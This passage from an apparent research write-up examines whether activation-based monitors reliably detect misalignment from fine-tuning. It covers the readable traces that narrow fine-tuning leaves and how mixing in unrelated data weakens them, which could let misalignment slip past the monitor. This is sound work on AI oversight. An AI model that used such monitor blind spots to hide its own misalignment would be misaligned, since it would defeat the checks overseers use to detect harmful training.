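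Internal monitoring can help choose which checkpoints to test behaviourally. Schreiber and Goldstein mention another possible signal, the similarity between the weight updates and a known misalignment direction, but the evidence for it is limited to models with 7 billion parameters. For a run with only eight checkpoints, testing them all is simpler. Some commercial fine-tuning services don't provide checkpoints. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

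### Why the test models may be too easy

Models fine-tuned on one narrow subject may be unusually easy to monitor. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. They compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, then averaged the differences. When they converted these averages into words, the results for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investing".

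They then gave GPT-5 this information and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Asking the models at most five questions, GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the information, it succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested this in three models by replacing the fine-tuned activations along the trace with the original ones. The change made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

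Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much of it. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad subject. These mixing experiments used models trained on false facts, and in some cases the models also learned the facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening.

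This matters for the trait-space monitor, which also measures an average shift on unrelated prompts. The 33 models included versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, all of which Nghiem and colleagues also used. Some of the monitor's success may therefore come from artificially strong traces. The two measurements overlap only partly, since the traces were strongest in the first few tokens and the monitor measures the last token before the reply.

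The extreme-sports comparison partly answers this concern. Both copies were trained on equally narrow data, yet the monitor could tell them apart, so it detects more than narrowness. But every example for the harmful copy encouraged recklessness, which is a constant theme. In practice, harmful examples may be scattered through a large, varied dataset. Kaplan's mixtures are closer to this case, but all of their examples were medical advice.

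A better test would train a model on harmful advice mixed with varied, unrelated text until it is as misaligned as a model trained on the advice alone. If the monitor's readings were much smaller in the mixed run, the monitor would miss misalignment in the kind of fine-tuning that companies are more likely to do. If the readings were similar, the team would have good reason to trust the monitor outside the laboratory, at least for models and training methods they have calibrated it on.
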